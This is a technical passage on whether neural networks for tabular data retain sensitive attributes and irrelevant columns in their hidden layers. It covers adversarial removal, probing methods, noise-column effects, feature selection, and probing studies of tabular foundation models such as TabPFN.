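The researchers reduced each attribute to two values: above or below 64 years, male or female, and white or non-white. They then used a network of the same design as the COVID-19 model to predict each attribute, first from the 30 columns and then from the COVID-19 model's hidden layer. The scores are AUCs. For sex, the AUC is the probability that the predicting network ranks a randomly chosen patient of one sex above a randomly chosen patient of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the hidden layer's margin over 0.5 as a share of the 30 columns' margin.

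| Attribute | AUC from the columns | AUC from the hidden layer | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.888 | 0.813 | 81% |
| Sex | 0.910 | 0.693 | 47% |
| Ethnicity | 0.674 | 0.627 | 73% |

The scores from the raw columns are high partly because the table includes both creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine, age and sex. Together, the two values give some information about the patient's age and sex, so deleting the age and sex columns does not fully remove that information.

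The hidden layer lost more than half of the margin for sex but only a fifth of the margin for age. The layer was probably not too small to hold the information, since it had 150 units for 30 columns. It may have kept more information about age because age helps to predict the test result, but Rohanian and colleagues do not report how closely each attribute is related to that result. They also do not report results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from training.

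The ethnicity scores are harder to interpret because hospital staff sometimes record ethnicity inaccurately and the researchers counted patients who had not stated theirs as non-white. The choice of measure matters here too. From the raw columns, the reader classified 61.7% of patients correctly, fewer than the 67% it would have got by calling everyone white, but its AUC of 0.674 shows that it found some information about ethnicity. In *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022), the gains from removing a sensitive attribute were very small when measured by AUC. Most earlier work had relied on accuracy.

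### Training a network to remove the attribute

One way to remove an attribute from a hidden layer is adversarial training, which *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) applied to two tables, *Diabetes* and *Adult*. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the hidden layer while the main network is still training. The adversary's weights change to reduce its own error, $L_{\text{adv}}$. The main network's weights change to reduce

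$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

so the main network benefits when the adversary fails. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this matters compared with the original task.

The method barely worked on the Heritage Health data. Song and Shmatikov found that it lowered a newly trained reader's accuracy on age only from 32.5% to 32.0%, while the main network's accuracy on the Charlson index fell from 84.3% to 80.2%. An alternative, which penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the layer and the attribute, lowered the reader's accuracy to 26.6% and the main network's to 82.6%.

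Rohanian and colleagues' adversarial training looks much more successful, but they tested it without retraining the reader. They fitted the reader to the original network's hidden layer and applied it unchanged to the new network, assuming that an attacker would not know how the new network encoded its data. With this reader, the AUC from the new network's hidden layer was 0.574 for age, 0.457 for sex and 0.511 for ethnicity. The network's AUC for COVID-19 itself fell by only 0.007 after adversarial training.

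A reader fitted to one network can fail on another that holds exactly the same information. In the network worked by hand earlier, the probe recovered the irrelevant input with the formula

$$x_2 = \frac{0.55h_2 - 0.45h_1}{0.15}.$$

Swapping the first two hidden units changes neither the predictions nor the information in the layer, but the old formula now gives $0.67x_1 - x_2$. Its $R^2$ falls from 1 to −3.4, while a retrained probe would still score 1. Two networks trained separately usually differ by far more than a swap.

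The other results fit this explanation. The AUC of 0.457 for sex is below chance, and Elazar and Goldberg point out that scores below chance are as informative as scores above it, since anyone can reverse the reader's answers. Rohanian and colleagues also trained a network to be robust to small disturbances of its hidden layer, without targeting any particular attribute, and the AUCs were again close to chance, at 0.472, 0.519 and 0.487. A useful control would apply the old reader to a second ordinary network, trained from different starting weights. If the reader failed there too, its failure after adversarial training would not be evidence that the training had removed the information.

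Even the adversary's own score is unreliable. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0%, which suggests complete removal. But when they froze the network and trained a new reader of identical design on the same messages, it reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the reader had scored 64.5%, so the training had removed some of the information, but the adversary's score did not show that any remained.

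A likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from a layer that keeps changing, whereas the new reader can be trained at length on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and up to ten adversaries at once. Each change reduced the leakage in some cases, but none removed the attributes completely, and combining them did not improve the results. With ten adversaries, the main network failed to learn its own task. They conclude that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted".

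Retraining the reader is necessary but may not be enough. The average log error of any reader gives only a lower limit on the information in the layer:

$$I(h; s) \ge H(s) - \text{log error},$$

where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute $s$ before anyone looks at the layer. A poor reader makes this limit low whatever the layer contains. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, found a striking example in tests on the *Adult* census table and the Heritage Health data. Some adversarially trained layers defeated a newly trained reader, but once the researchers rescaled the activations to a standard range, a reader of similar or lower complexity could easily recover the attribute. The weight-decay example showed how this can happen, because a trace can become very small without disappearing.

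Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a much larger check, applying eight removal methods to six datasets and using software to search for the best reader for each resulting layer. For the deterministic methods, including adversarial training, readers often still scored well above chance, even at strong removal settings. Methods that added randomness or rounded the activations to a few values worked better.

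Cerrato and colleagues also prove that a layer preserves all information about an attribute if it never maps two different inputs to the same activations. Training a network of such layers can make the attribute harder to read but cannot remove it. The theorem does not cover the limited precision of real computers or ReLU, which can map different inputs to the same activations. But in their experiments, adversarial training did not consistently remove the attribute from ReLU networks either.

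### Leakage from newer tabular representations

Adversarial training did much better in an experiment with tabular foundation models. These networks are pretrained on many tables and make predictions for a new table from labelled rows given as input. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) had them predict income from Alabama census data without giving them each person's sex, race or age. The researchers trained a new reader on each representation and averaged the results over the three attributes.

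| What the reader was given | AUC for the sensitive attribute |
|---|---|
| Raw columns | 0.783 |
| Ordinary pretrained model | 0.746 |
| Model with strong adversarial pretraining | 0.542 |

XGBoost, which combines decision trees, was used to predict the attribute from each model's activations. Its margin over chance was 87% of the margin from the raw columns for the ordinary model, and 15% for the adversarial one. Shrinking the activations hid the attribute in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but it would not hide it from XGBoost, because trees split values at thresholds. A different classifier might still recover more information about the attribute.

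The model may have succeeded partly because of its pretraining, in which Kenfack and colleagues repeatedly removed a randomly chosen column from the input and trained the model to hide it. They did this with many artificial tables before the model saw the census data. Hiding attributes made the adversarial models 2% to 11% less accurate than the best ordinary one over 120 census tasks.

Very small representations can also leak less. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) describes an encoder that is trained on a prediction task and compresses each record to two numbers. On two tables of credit customers, predictions of a sensitive attribute from those numbers were no more accurate than the baseline, although the numbers predicted default slightly better than the raw columns did. This fits the earlier finding that narrow layers cannot hold many columns. The evidence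 is limited because Samuelson works for the company behind the method and measured leakage by accuracy, which can miss a weak signal. On a set of handwritten digits, the two numbers did reveal whether a digit was odd, as they should if they identify the digit.

Some representations of patient records also seem to contain little information about sex. *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) compared several ways of summarising hospital measurements over time, including one in which a language model first describes them in words. For every representation, the classifier used to predict gender from it gave the same answer for all patients. This is weaker evidence than an AUC near 0.5, because a classifier can give everyone the same answer while its scores still rank patients better than chance.

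### Readable attributes and discrimination

Finding sex or age in a hidden layer does not show that a network discriminates. The output may not depend on that information, as in the network worked by hand. In Cerrato and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the adversarially trained network's decisions were fairly even between groups, although the sensitive attribute could still be recovered from its hidden layer.

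Learning that a representation lacks an attribute tells us more than learning that it contains one. Gupta and colleagues prove that the mutual information between a representation and a two-valued attribute limits how much the rate of favourable decisions can differ between the two groups, for any decision rule based on that representation. If the mutual information is zero, the rates must be equal. However, a reader's failure to recover the attribute doesn't prove that the information is zero, and equal rates are only one definition of fairness.

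Unequal predictions can also have a legitimate medical cause. If a disease becomes more common with age, an accurate risk score will usually be higher for older patients, so it will reveal something about a patient's age. A researcher could separate this from unfair treatment by comparing older and younger patients whose relevant health is the same. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), which studies medical images, similarly finds that a correlation between the score and age can reveal a dependence, but that identifying its source requires a matched comparison.

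In those image models, the amount of demographic information in a layer did not predict how much the model relied on it. On one set of eye photographs, a linear probe recovered age less well from DINOv2 ($R^2$ of 0.34) than from RETFound (0.65), yet erasing age harmed DINOv2 more than any other model compared. The erasure was incomplete, because a small nonlinear probe could still recover age after linear probes had fallen to chance.

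The strength of the encoding can also be a misleading guide to privacy risk, which is a separate concern from discrimination. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examined three models for chest X-rays. The model that encoded demographics most strongly also leaked the most, but within each model, patients whose demographics were strongly encoded were generally not more vulnerable. This means a hospital could not use a probe to find the patients most in need of protection.

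Occlusion and permutation importance can't score a deleted attribute such as sex, because they work by changing a column and these tables no longer have one for it. The closest available score might be the one for haemoglobin, which tends to be higher in men. A high score could mean that the network uses haemoglobin as a sign of illness, of sex or of both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

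Publishing such scores can help reveal the missing attribute. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, describes experiments by Duddu and Boutet on four datasets and four kinds of model. Explanations of a model's predictions revealed race or sex better than the predictions alone did. They could reveal these attributes even when neither the input nor the training data included them. The review recommends comparing any such attack with what an attacker could guess from group sizes and related columns.

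## Adding noise columns to real tables

A hidden layer can encode irrelevant columns without harming the network's predictions, as long as the output doesn't depend on them. But with a finite table, the chance correlations described earlier also make the output depend slightly on these columns. One irrelevant column has little effect, but a few hundred can ruin the predictions.

### How chance correlations add up

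Suppose the target is again $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the table also has $k$ noise columns. Each has variance 1 and is independent of the target and of every other column. With $n$ training rows, least squares gives each noise column a coefficient $b_j$ of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On a new row, the noise columns together shift the prediction by $\sum_j b_jx_j$, and the average square of that shift is

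$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j^2 \approx \frac{k\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The added error doubles when the number of noise columns doubles, and halves when the number of rows doubles. This approximation needs $k$ to be much smaller than $n$. For normally distributed columns and a fit without a constant term, the exact average is $k\sigma^2/(n-k-2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ it gives:

| Noise columns | Added squared error, 400 rows | Added squared error, 10,000 rows |
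|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.020 |

The noise in the target alone causes an error of 1. With 400 rows, 200 noise columns double that error. With 100 noise columns, the error on new rows rises to 1.34, but this increase is easy to miss because the typical coefficient is only 0.06 and the training error falls to about 0.75.

Weight decay helps less here than it did with the leftover in the worked network. In this example it divides every coefficient by about the same number, so halving the noise coefficients also halves the coefficient of $x_1$. The Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of each coefficient instead of its square, subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient's absolute size and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. With 400 rows and a few noise columns, subtracting 0.15 would set about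 99.7% of the noise coefficients to zero and leave the coefficient of $x_1$ at about 0.85.

### Perceptrons and decision trees

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared neural networks with ensembles of decision trees on 45 real tables. They used at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison and tried about 400 settings for each model. The tree ensembles performed better however much the networks were tuned.

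To find out why, the researchers kept only the numeric columns of the classification tables. They ranked these columns with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and removed the least important first. Gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, lost little accuracy even with half the columns gone. They did badly when trained on the removed half alone. Most of the removed columns therefore carried little information, rather than duplicating the columns that remained.

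Removing columns narrowed the gap between the trees and a ResNet, here a perceptron with skip connections. Adding columns of random numbers widened it.

Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, repeated the test on 12 tables, some with about 500,000 rows. They added random columns until these made up 50% or 75% of each table. The results below are averages over the eight classification tables.

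| Model | 50% noise columns | 75% noise columns |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, all columns | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| XGBoost, all columns | 71.3% | 69.7% |
| Perceptron, selected columns only | 71.3% | 71.2% |

Raising the share of noise columns from 50% to 75% lowered the perceptron's accuracy by 2.5 points and XGBoost's by 1.5, so noise also hurts tree models. The gap between the two models was larger on a table of Californian house prices, where the perceptron's error rose by 10% and XGBoost's by 1%. Cherepanova and colleagues had tuned the perceptron's weight decay and dropout, so these standard remedies did not solve the problem.

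### The argument from rotation

Grinsztajn and colleagues trace the perceptron's weakness to rotation invariance. Rotating a table replaces its columns with mixtures of them while keeping the distances between rows the same. For any rotation matrix $U$,

$$Wx = (WU^\top)(Ux),$$

so a first layer with weights $WU^\top$ computes from the rotated row exactly what $W$ computes from the original one. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with equal variances, $W$ and $WU^\top$ are equally likely starting points, and plain gradient descent preserves the match throughout training. The network learns equally well from distance and item count as from two arbitrary mixtures of them. It gains nothing from the fact that columns in real tables usually mean something on their own.

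A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it can ignore a noise column by never splitting on it. A rotation mixes the columns, so every column then contains some of the noise. In Grinsztajn and colleagues' experiment, random rotations left the ResNet's accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the trees' accuracy so much that the networks overtook them. The trees lost less accuracy when the researchers removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, which supports the link between this loss and uninformative columns.

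Grinsztajn and colleagues also cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of rows a rotation-invariant method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Least squares is rotation-invariant, and the formula $k\sigma^2/n$ shows the same growth. With ten times as many noise columns, least squares needs ten times as many rows to keep the added error the same.

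*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) points out that an algorithm could escape the limits of rotation invariance by using the known correlations between the original columns to work out the rotation and undo it. The paper uses small pictures of clothing to test whether ordinary training does anything similar. A standard perceptron and a variant without rotation invariance both reached 85% accuracy on clean data, but the standard one was worse at ignoring noisy inputs. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the argument to classification with a single-layer network, whose training is spread over many irrelevant directions.

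### Later tabular networks

Several later designs break the symmetry. The FT-Transformer turns each column into its own list of numbers before attention combines them. With 50% noise columns, it averaged 73.0% on Cherepanova and colleagues' classification tables, and it was about as robust to added noise as XGBoost.

A plain perceptron can also break the symmetry through its starting weights. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) connected each hidden unit to only a few inputs at the start. In a wide layer, some units will start with the right inputs by chance and learn from fewer rows. On 16 of Grinsztajn and colleagues' classification tasks, wider layers and sparse starting weights improved accuracy, and these networks sometimes beat tuned random forests.

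TabM (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2025) trains many perceptrons together that share most of their weights. *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) finds that averaging over these perceptrons shrinks the part of the gradient that comes from noise in the target more than it shrinks the useful part. Noise in the target also causes irrelevant columns to get nonzero coefficients by chance, so TabM should be less affected by such columns than a single perceptron, but the experiment did not add irrelevant columns.

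By 2025, trees no longer had a clear lead. *MultiTab* (2025) grouped tables by their ratio of columns to rows. When the ratio was low, XGBoost and TabR, a network that looks up similar rows, did best on average. When it was high, networks with attention between columns did best, while networks that rely on similar rows were less dependable. These were existing tables, though, and a table with many columns does not necessarily have many irrelevant ones. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), the pretrained network TabPFN stayed accurate with only 2 informative columns among as many as 512, so pretraining may also help.

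### Selecting columns with Deep Lasso

A simpler remedy is to remove the noise columns and train again. To choose which to remove, Cherepanova and colleagues developed Deep Lasso, which trains a network to minimise

$$\alpha L + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial X^{(j)}} \right\rVert_2.$$

Here $L$ is the training error, $m$ is the number of columns and $X^{(j)}$ is column $j$ of the training table. The derivative is a vector with one slope for each row, which is the rate at which the error changes with that row's value in column $j$. The double bars give the length of this vector. Because the length is not squared, the penalty can push all of a column's slopes towards zero together, much as the Lasso does with a single coefficient. For linear regression, applying the penalty to the slopes of the output instead of the error gives exactly the ordinary Lasso.

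After training, the length of a column's list serves as its importance score. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a new perceptron on only the top-scoring columns, keeping as many as the table had before they added noise. When 75% of the columns were noise, this selection raised the perceptron's average accuracy from 66.8% to 71.2%, above that of XGBoost with all the columns. The noise columns had therefore affected the first perceptron's predictions as well as its hidden layers.

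Two simpler methods avoided pure noise better than Deep Lasso. When 75% of the columns were noise, an average of 85% of the columns Deep Lasso selected were original, compared with 90% for XGBoost's importance scores and 88% for a simple test of each column against the target. Selecting a noise column isn't always a serious mistake, because some original columns may be just as useless. On the *Jannis* table, 42% of the columns Deep Lasso selected were noise, but the perceptron's accuracy still rose from 67.1% to 72.1%.

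Deep Lasso failed on *Gesture*, a table about hand movements. When 75% of the columns were noise, only 26% of the columns it selected were original, about what random choice would give. The random forest selected only original columns. A perceptron trained on the forest's selection reached 61.0% accuracy, compared with 47.9% on Deep Lasso's. The scoring network probably never learned which columns mattered, so its slopes could not be used to identify them.

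Deep Lasso's advantage appeared with two harder kinds of extra column, noisy copies of original columns and products of two original columns. When either kind made up 75% of the table, perceptrons trained on the columns Deep Lasso selected had the best average rank. Extra columns also do less damage when they carry information. When half the columns in a table of eye movements were extra, the perceptron's accuracy was 53.8% with pure noise, 55.7% with noisy copies and 63.1% with products.

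Deep Lasso discourages a network from using a column but does not remove the column from the hidden layer. In the network worked by hand, the output's slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero, so the penalty for $x_2$ is also zero and the trace of $x_2$ in the hidden layer stays readable. Cherepanova and colleagues also tested a penalty on each column's first-layer weights, which would shrink that trace directly.

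### A few relevant columns among thousands

In 2024, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues tested whether importance scores could distinguish a few relevant columns from many irrelevant ones (*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*). They made artificial tables of 1,000 rows with a yes-or-no target. In the *ring* table, the target is yes when two columns, treated as coordinates, give a point on a ring. In the *XOR* table, it is yes when exactly one of two columns is above 0.5. Two more tables combine these rules, and one of them adds a rule based on the sum of two further columns. They then added noise columns to each table, for a total of up to 2,048 columns.

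They tested ten attribution methods, including saliency (the average absolute slope of the output) and Shapley values, on a perceptron with two hidden layers of 16 units. They also tested networks with built-in column selection and methods that use no network, such as random forests. For a table with $p$ relevant columns, a method's score was the share of its $p$ top-ranked columns that were relevant. The table shows each method's average score over all table sizes, along with the average that random ranking would achieve.

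| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 18.2% | 18.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Saliency | 31.8% | 57.6% | 34.6% | 53.9% |
| Shapley values | 33.3% | 55.3% | 32.9% | 52.8% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Random forest | 100.0% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |

Even random ranking averages at least 18% because the smallest tables contain no noise columns, so any ranking scores 100% on them. Without those tables, saliency found 25% of the relevant columns in the ring tables and 53% in the XOR tables.

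LassoNet, a network that uses a column only if the column's direct link to the output is active, did best on XOR. Random forests did poorly there because splitting on either relevant column alone does not separate the two classes. A fifth table, *DAG*, had 7 columns that caused the target and many others that were only correlated with it. Saliency found one of the seven on average, and Shapley values computed from a random forest found two.

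Passemiers and colleagues conclude that scores computed from neural networks are still far from reliable when a few interacting columns lie among many noisy ones. That is a fair warning to anyone using the scores to learn about the data, but the problem was probably more with the network than with the scores. On the ring table, the network's predictions were close to guessing once there were more than 32 columns, so it had learned little about the ring that any score could reveal. The ten attribution methods work in quite different ways, yet their results were within five points of one another on each of the four tables above.

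The researchers also trained the perceptron on noise columns alone, without early stopping, which limits overfitting. With 64 columns it fitted all 1,000 answers. That network has 1,329 adjustable weights and constants, more than one for each answer. Its output must depend on the noise columns, since the table contains nothing else, so a nonzero score for them correctly describes the network. The score would be wrong only as a claim about what determines the target.

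### Overfitted model or faulty score

A noise column can therefore get a nonzero score either because the network uses it or because the scoring method wrongly gives a nonzero score to a column the network does not use. Garson's algorithm made this mistake on the network in the worked example.

Comparing training rows with rows held out of training helps distinguish these cases. Suppose the noise column in the least-squares model with 400 rows has a coefficient of 0.05.

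| Measurement for the noise column | Training rows | Held-out rows, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the slope | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Change in squared error after shuffling the column | +0.005 | 0 |
| Change in squared error after refitting without the column | +0.0025 | −0.0025 |

Shuffling the column raises the training error because the model fitted the coefficient to noise in the training rows. On held-out rows, a shuffled value is no worse than the real one, since neither is related to the target. If the model ignored the column, shuffling it would not change any prediction, and a nonzero importance score would be an error of the method.

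Computing the slope on held-out rows does not filter out overfitting, because the slope is the same on training and held-out rows. Passemiers and colleagues used held-out rows for all their attribution scores, but slopes and changes in the output do not depend on whether the prediction is right. Held-out rows can reveal overfitting only if the score compares predictions with the true target. Even then, shuffling a noise column gives an average score of zero only if the column is also independent of the other columns, which the near-copies in Ewald and colleagues' simulation were not.

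Retraining without the column instead tests whether having it helps. If the held-out error stays the same or falls, the column was not needed. This does not show whether the original network used it, because the network in the worked example could also be retrained without $x_2$ and still predict perfectly. If the error consistently rises, the column was useful, which can happen even when it is unrelated to the target.

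The effect of a single noise column is usually too small to measure this way, because a change of 0.0025 can easily be smaller than the differences between training runs. The effect of removing many suspected noise columns together is easier to measure. In the earlier example with 100 of them, it would lower the error on new rows from 1.34 to 1.00. Choosing the columns without using the held-out rows keeps the comparison fair, and repeating the training from several random starts shows whether the improvement exceeds the variation between runs.

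## Models pretrained on many tables

Badger suggested that a network keeps columns it does not need because the model "cannot be sure" which inputs matter. That explanation was weak for a network trained on one target, but it is literally true of a tabular foundation model, because its developers fix the weights before anyone has chosen the table or the target. The same weights must work both on tables where the order amount is irrelevant and on tables where it is the only column that matters.

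### Predicting without training

TabPFN (Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Network) was the first of these models to come into wide use. Its developers pretrain it on millions of artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random rule, usually a structural causal model, which computes some columns from others and adds noise. The program fills the table using this rule and picks one column as the target. The model receives some rows with their target values, called the context, and predicts the target for the remaining rows, called queries. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve these predictions, and the process repeats with a new table. Later versions of TabPFN also trained on tables with missing values, outliers and uninformative columns, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Pretraining therefore rewards the model for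 ignoring columns that do not help it predict the target.

To predict delivery times, a user gives the pretrained model 1,000 past orders with their delivery times, together with tonight's orders. The network predicts tonight's delivery times in one pass, without any change to its weights. If the user replaces the past delivery times with the customers' tips, the same network predicts tips.

With perfect pretraining, the prediction for a query $x$ and a context $D$ would be

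$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, r)\,p(r \mid D)\,dr,$$

where $r$ ranges over all the rules the program can generate. This averages the predictions of every rule, giving more weight to rules that are common in pretraining and fit the context well.

The models divide a table into tokens in different ways, which *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares.

| Model | Pretraining tables | What one token represents |
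|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | Artificial | Two columns of one row |
| Mitra | Artificial | One cell |
| TabICLv2, TabPFN-3 | Artificial | A whole row, compressed from its columns |
| TabDPT | Real | A whole row |

In TabPFN v2, each row also has an answer token, which represents the target. In a query row, this token starts as a placeholder. Each of the 12 layers combines information across the columns of a row and across the rows of a column, and the model computes its prediction from the query row's answer token after the last layer.

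How much information about the columns a model's activations must keep depends on when the model receives the labels. The original TabICL compressed each row before using the labels, so the compressed row had to keep any column that might be relevant. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a model that uses the labels from the start, as TabPFN v2 does. Such a model can drop a column once the context shows that it is irrelevant. Badger's phrase therefore describes the weights of these models, but not necessarily their activations on a particular table.

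### What probes recover

A perceptron trained on one table stores the rule for that table in its weights. TabPFN's weights are the same for every table, so it has to represent the rule in its activations. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) looked for the rule by generating tables with the target $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, running TabPFN v2 on each table separately, and training probes to predict $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the activations. The probes did poorly even on their own training data.

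The researchers then merged the tables into one and added a column marking which pair of coefficients applied to each row. Linear probes could now recover the coefficients, with $R^2$ rising sharply at layer 6. However, the researchers acknowledge that the probes probably relied on recognising each row's pair, which the added column identifies. The result is therefore weak evidence that TabPFN represents a coefficient as a quantity in its own right.

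They also used tables with the target $z = a \cdot b + c$ and found that a linear probe could recover the product $a \cdot b$ from the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the model computes the product first and then adds $c$. But $a \cdot b = z - c$, so a linear probe can recover the product from any layer that holds both the answer and $c$. The answer was readable from layer 5, no later than the product, so these results don't show whether the model computes the product first.

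Their last experiment is the most relevant to unneeded columns. From layer 5, probes on the answer token alone could recover $a$, $b$ and $c$. A query's answer token contains none of these values at the start, so attention must have copied them there. But all three inputs affect $z$, so the experiment cannot show whether TabPFN would also have copied an irrelevant fourth column. An untrained network might copy the inputs too, since random attention mixes the columns, and Gupta, Sethi and Kumar do not report that baseline.

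Other studies probe for the target class. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Biloš, Wilson and colleagues fitted linear probes to the context rows and tested them on the queries, using 49 datasets. In TabPFN v2, average accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. Probe accuracy in Mitra also peaked at layer 9. In TabICLv2, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 0.824 after the first of the 12 layers that combine rows, compared with 0.864 for the complete model.

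Layer 8 of TabPFN v2 appears to hold what the model needs to compare a query with the context rows, in a form that a linear probe on single rows cannot read. Layer 9 is computed from layer 8, so the jump at layer 9 does not mean that information about the class first appears there. At layer 9, each query attends mainly to a few context rows, and an attention-weighted vote among their labels has a correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention in this layer uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the score for always guessing the most common class.

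A better decoder can extract good predictions from earlier layers. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) used artificial tables to train a separate decoder for each layer. With these decoders, all six models they studied, including TabPFN v2, gave good predictions from early layers.

In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied the 24 layers of TabPFN-3 that combine rows, using 272 datasets. A linear probe predicted the class well by layer 2. On 72 of the datasets, a readout fitted separately to each layer reached 82.2% accuracy at layer 2 and 85.6% at the last layer. The number of directions that accounted for 90% of the variation in each layer rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell sharply near the output. A network with random weights followed a different pattern.

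The late fall in the count might mean that TabPFN-3 discards irrelevant columns once it has computed an answer. But the count isn't enough to establish this, because information can account for very little of the variation and still be easy to decode, as it was in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

Three studies did look for information other than the target or the inputs to a known formula:

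- Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, compared each of TabPFN v2's 2,304 activations with emergency patients' diagnosis codes while the model predicted other outcomes, such as transfer to intensive care. Most activations were not specific to any code. The best match was statistically significant for two of the four outcomes.
- Kenfack and colleagues recovered sex, race and age from a small TabPFN that had not received them, as described earlier.
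- *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to work out which columns cause which others from TabPFN's frozen activations. It did best on layers 4 to 6, and worse when the model's weights were degraded.

These are the most direct tests for information beyond the target, but none uses a column known to be irrelevant. A diagnosis is related to a patient's vital signs and often to the outcome, and age helps predict income. Causal relations between columns may also help the model predict the target.

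### Noise columns in the input

Studies of columns known to be irrelevant have mainly measured how those columns affect predictions. In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added up to seven noise columns per original column to 350 artificial regression tables, each with five relevant columns, and to 42 real ones. They made the noise columns for the real tables by shuffling the rows of the original columns, which kept the values realistic but broke their link with the target. The table shows the median fall in $R^2$ with seven noise columns per original column.

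| Model | Artificial tables | Real tables |
|---|---|---|
| TabDPT | 0.0370 | 0.0713 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | −0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the models use noise columns. They shuffled one noise column among the queries, left the context unchanged, and recorded how far the predictions moved. Unlike permutation importance, this measure does not depend on whether the predictions get worse. On the 42 real tables, TabDPT's predictions moved more than 8.5 times as far as TabPFN v2's, and they moved further on every table. TabPFN v2 still responded to noise columns, but much less than to the original ones.

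The mathematics of a simple case shows how a pretrained model can suppress noise columns so well. Suppose that a table has $n$ rows and $d$ uncorrelated columns of variance 1, that only one column affects the target, and that any column is equally likely to be the one. Let $c_j$ be the least-squares coefficient of column $j$ and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the target. Zhao and colleagues show that the best estimate of each coefficient is

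$$\hat\beta_j = \lambda\,q_j\,c_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(n\lambda c_j^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\exp\!\big(n\lambda c_i^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability, given the context, that column $j$ is the relevant one. The factor $\lambda$ shrinks all the coefficients equally. If every column affects the target, each $q_j$ is 1 and only this shrinkage remains.

Suppose a table has 100 rows and 10 columns, the noise level is $\sigma = 1.5$ (one of the levels in their experiments), and the true coefficients have a total variance of 1. Chance correlations then give an irrelevant column a typical least-squares coefficient of 0.15. Suppose the relevant column gets a coefficient of 0.5.

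| Method | Relevant column | Each irrelevant column | Squared error added by the nine irrelevant columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Best if all ten columns matter | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Best if only one column matters | 0.46 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The second row has the same weakness as weight decay, because it shrinks the relevant coefficient along with the others. The third row assumes that most columns are irrelevant, which cannot be learned from the 100 rows of data. Pretraining on tables with many irrelevant columns can build that assumption into the weights.

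A model's design affects how easily it learns this calculation. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on such tables, some with one token for each row and others with one for each cell. They measured each model's error as its squared distance from the best possible prediction, divided by that prediction's average square. The error was higher with row tokens than with cell tokens, by 0.34 when one column in ten mattered and by 0.63 when one in twenty did. The difference almost disappeared when every column mattered. Row tokens could therefore explain part of TabDPT's weakness, although TabDPT also differs from the other models in its pretraining data.

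### Attention to a column

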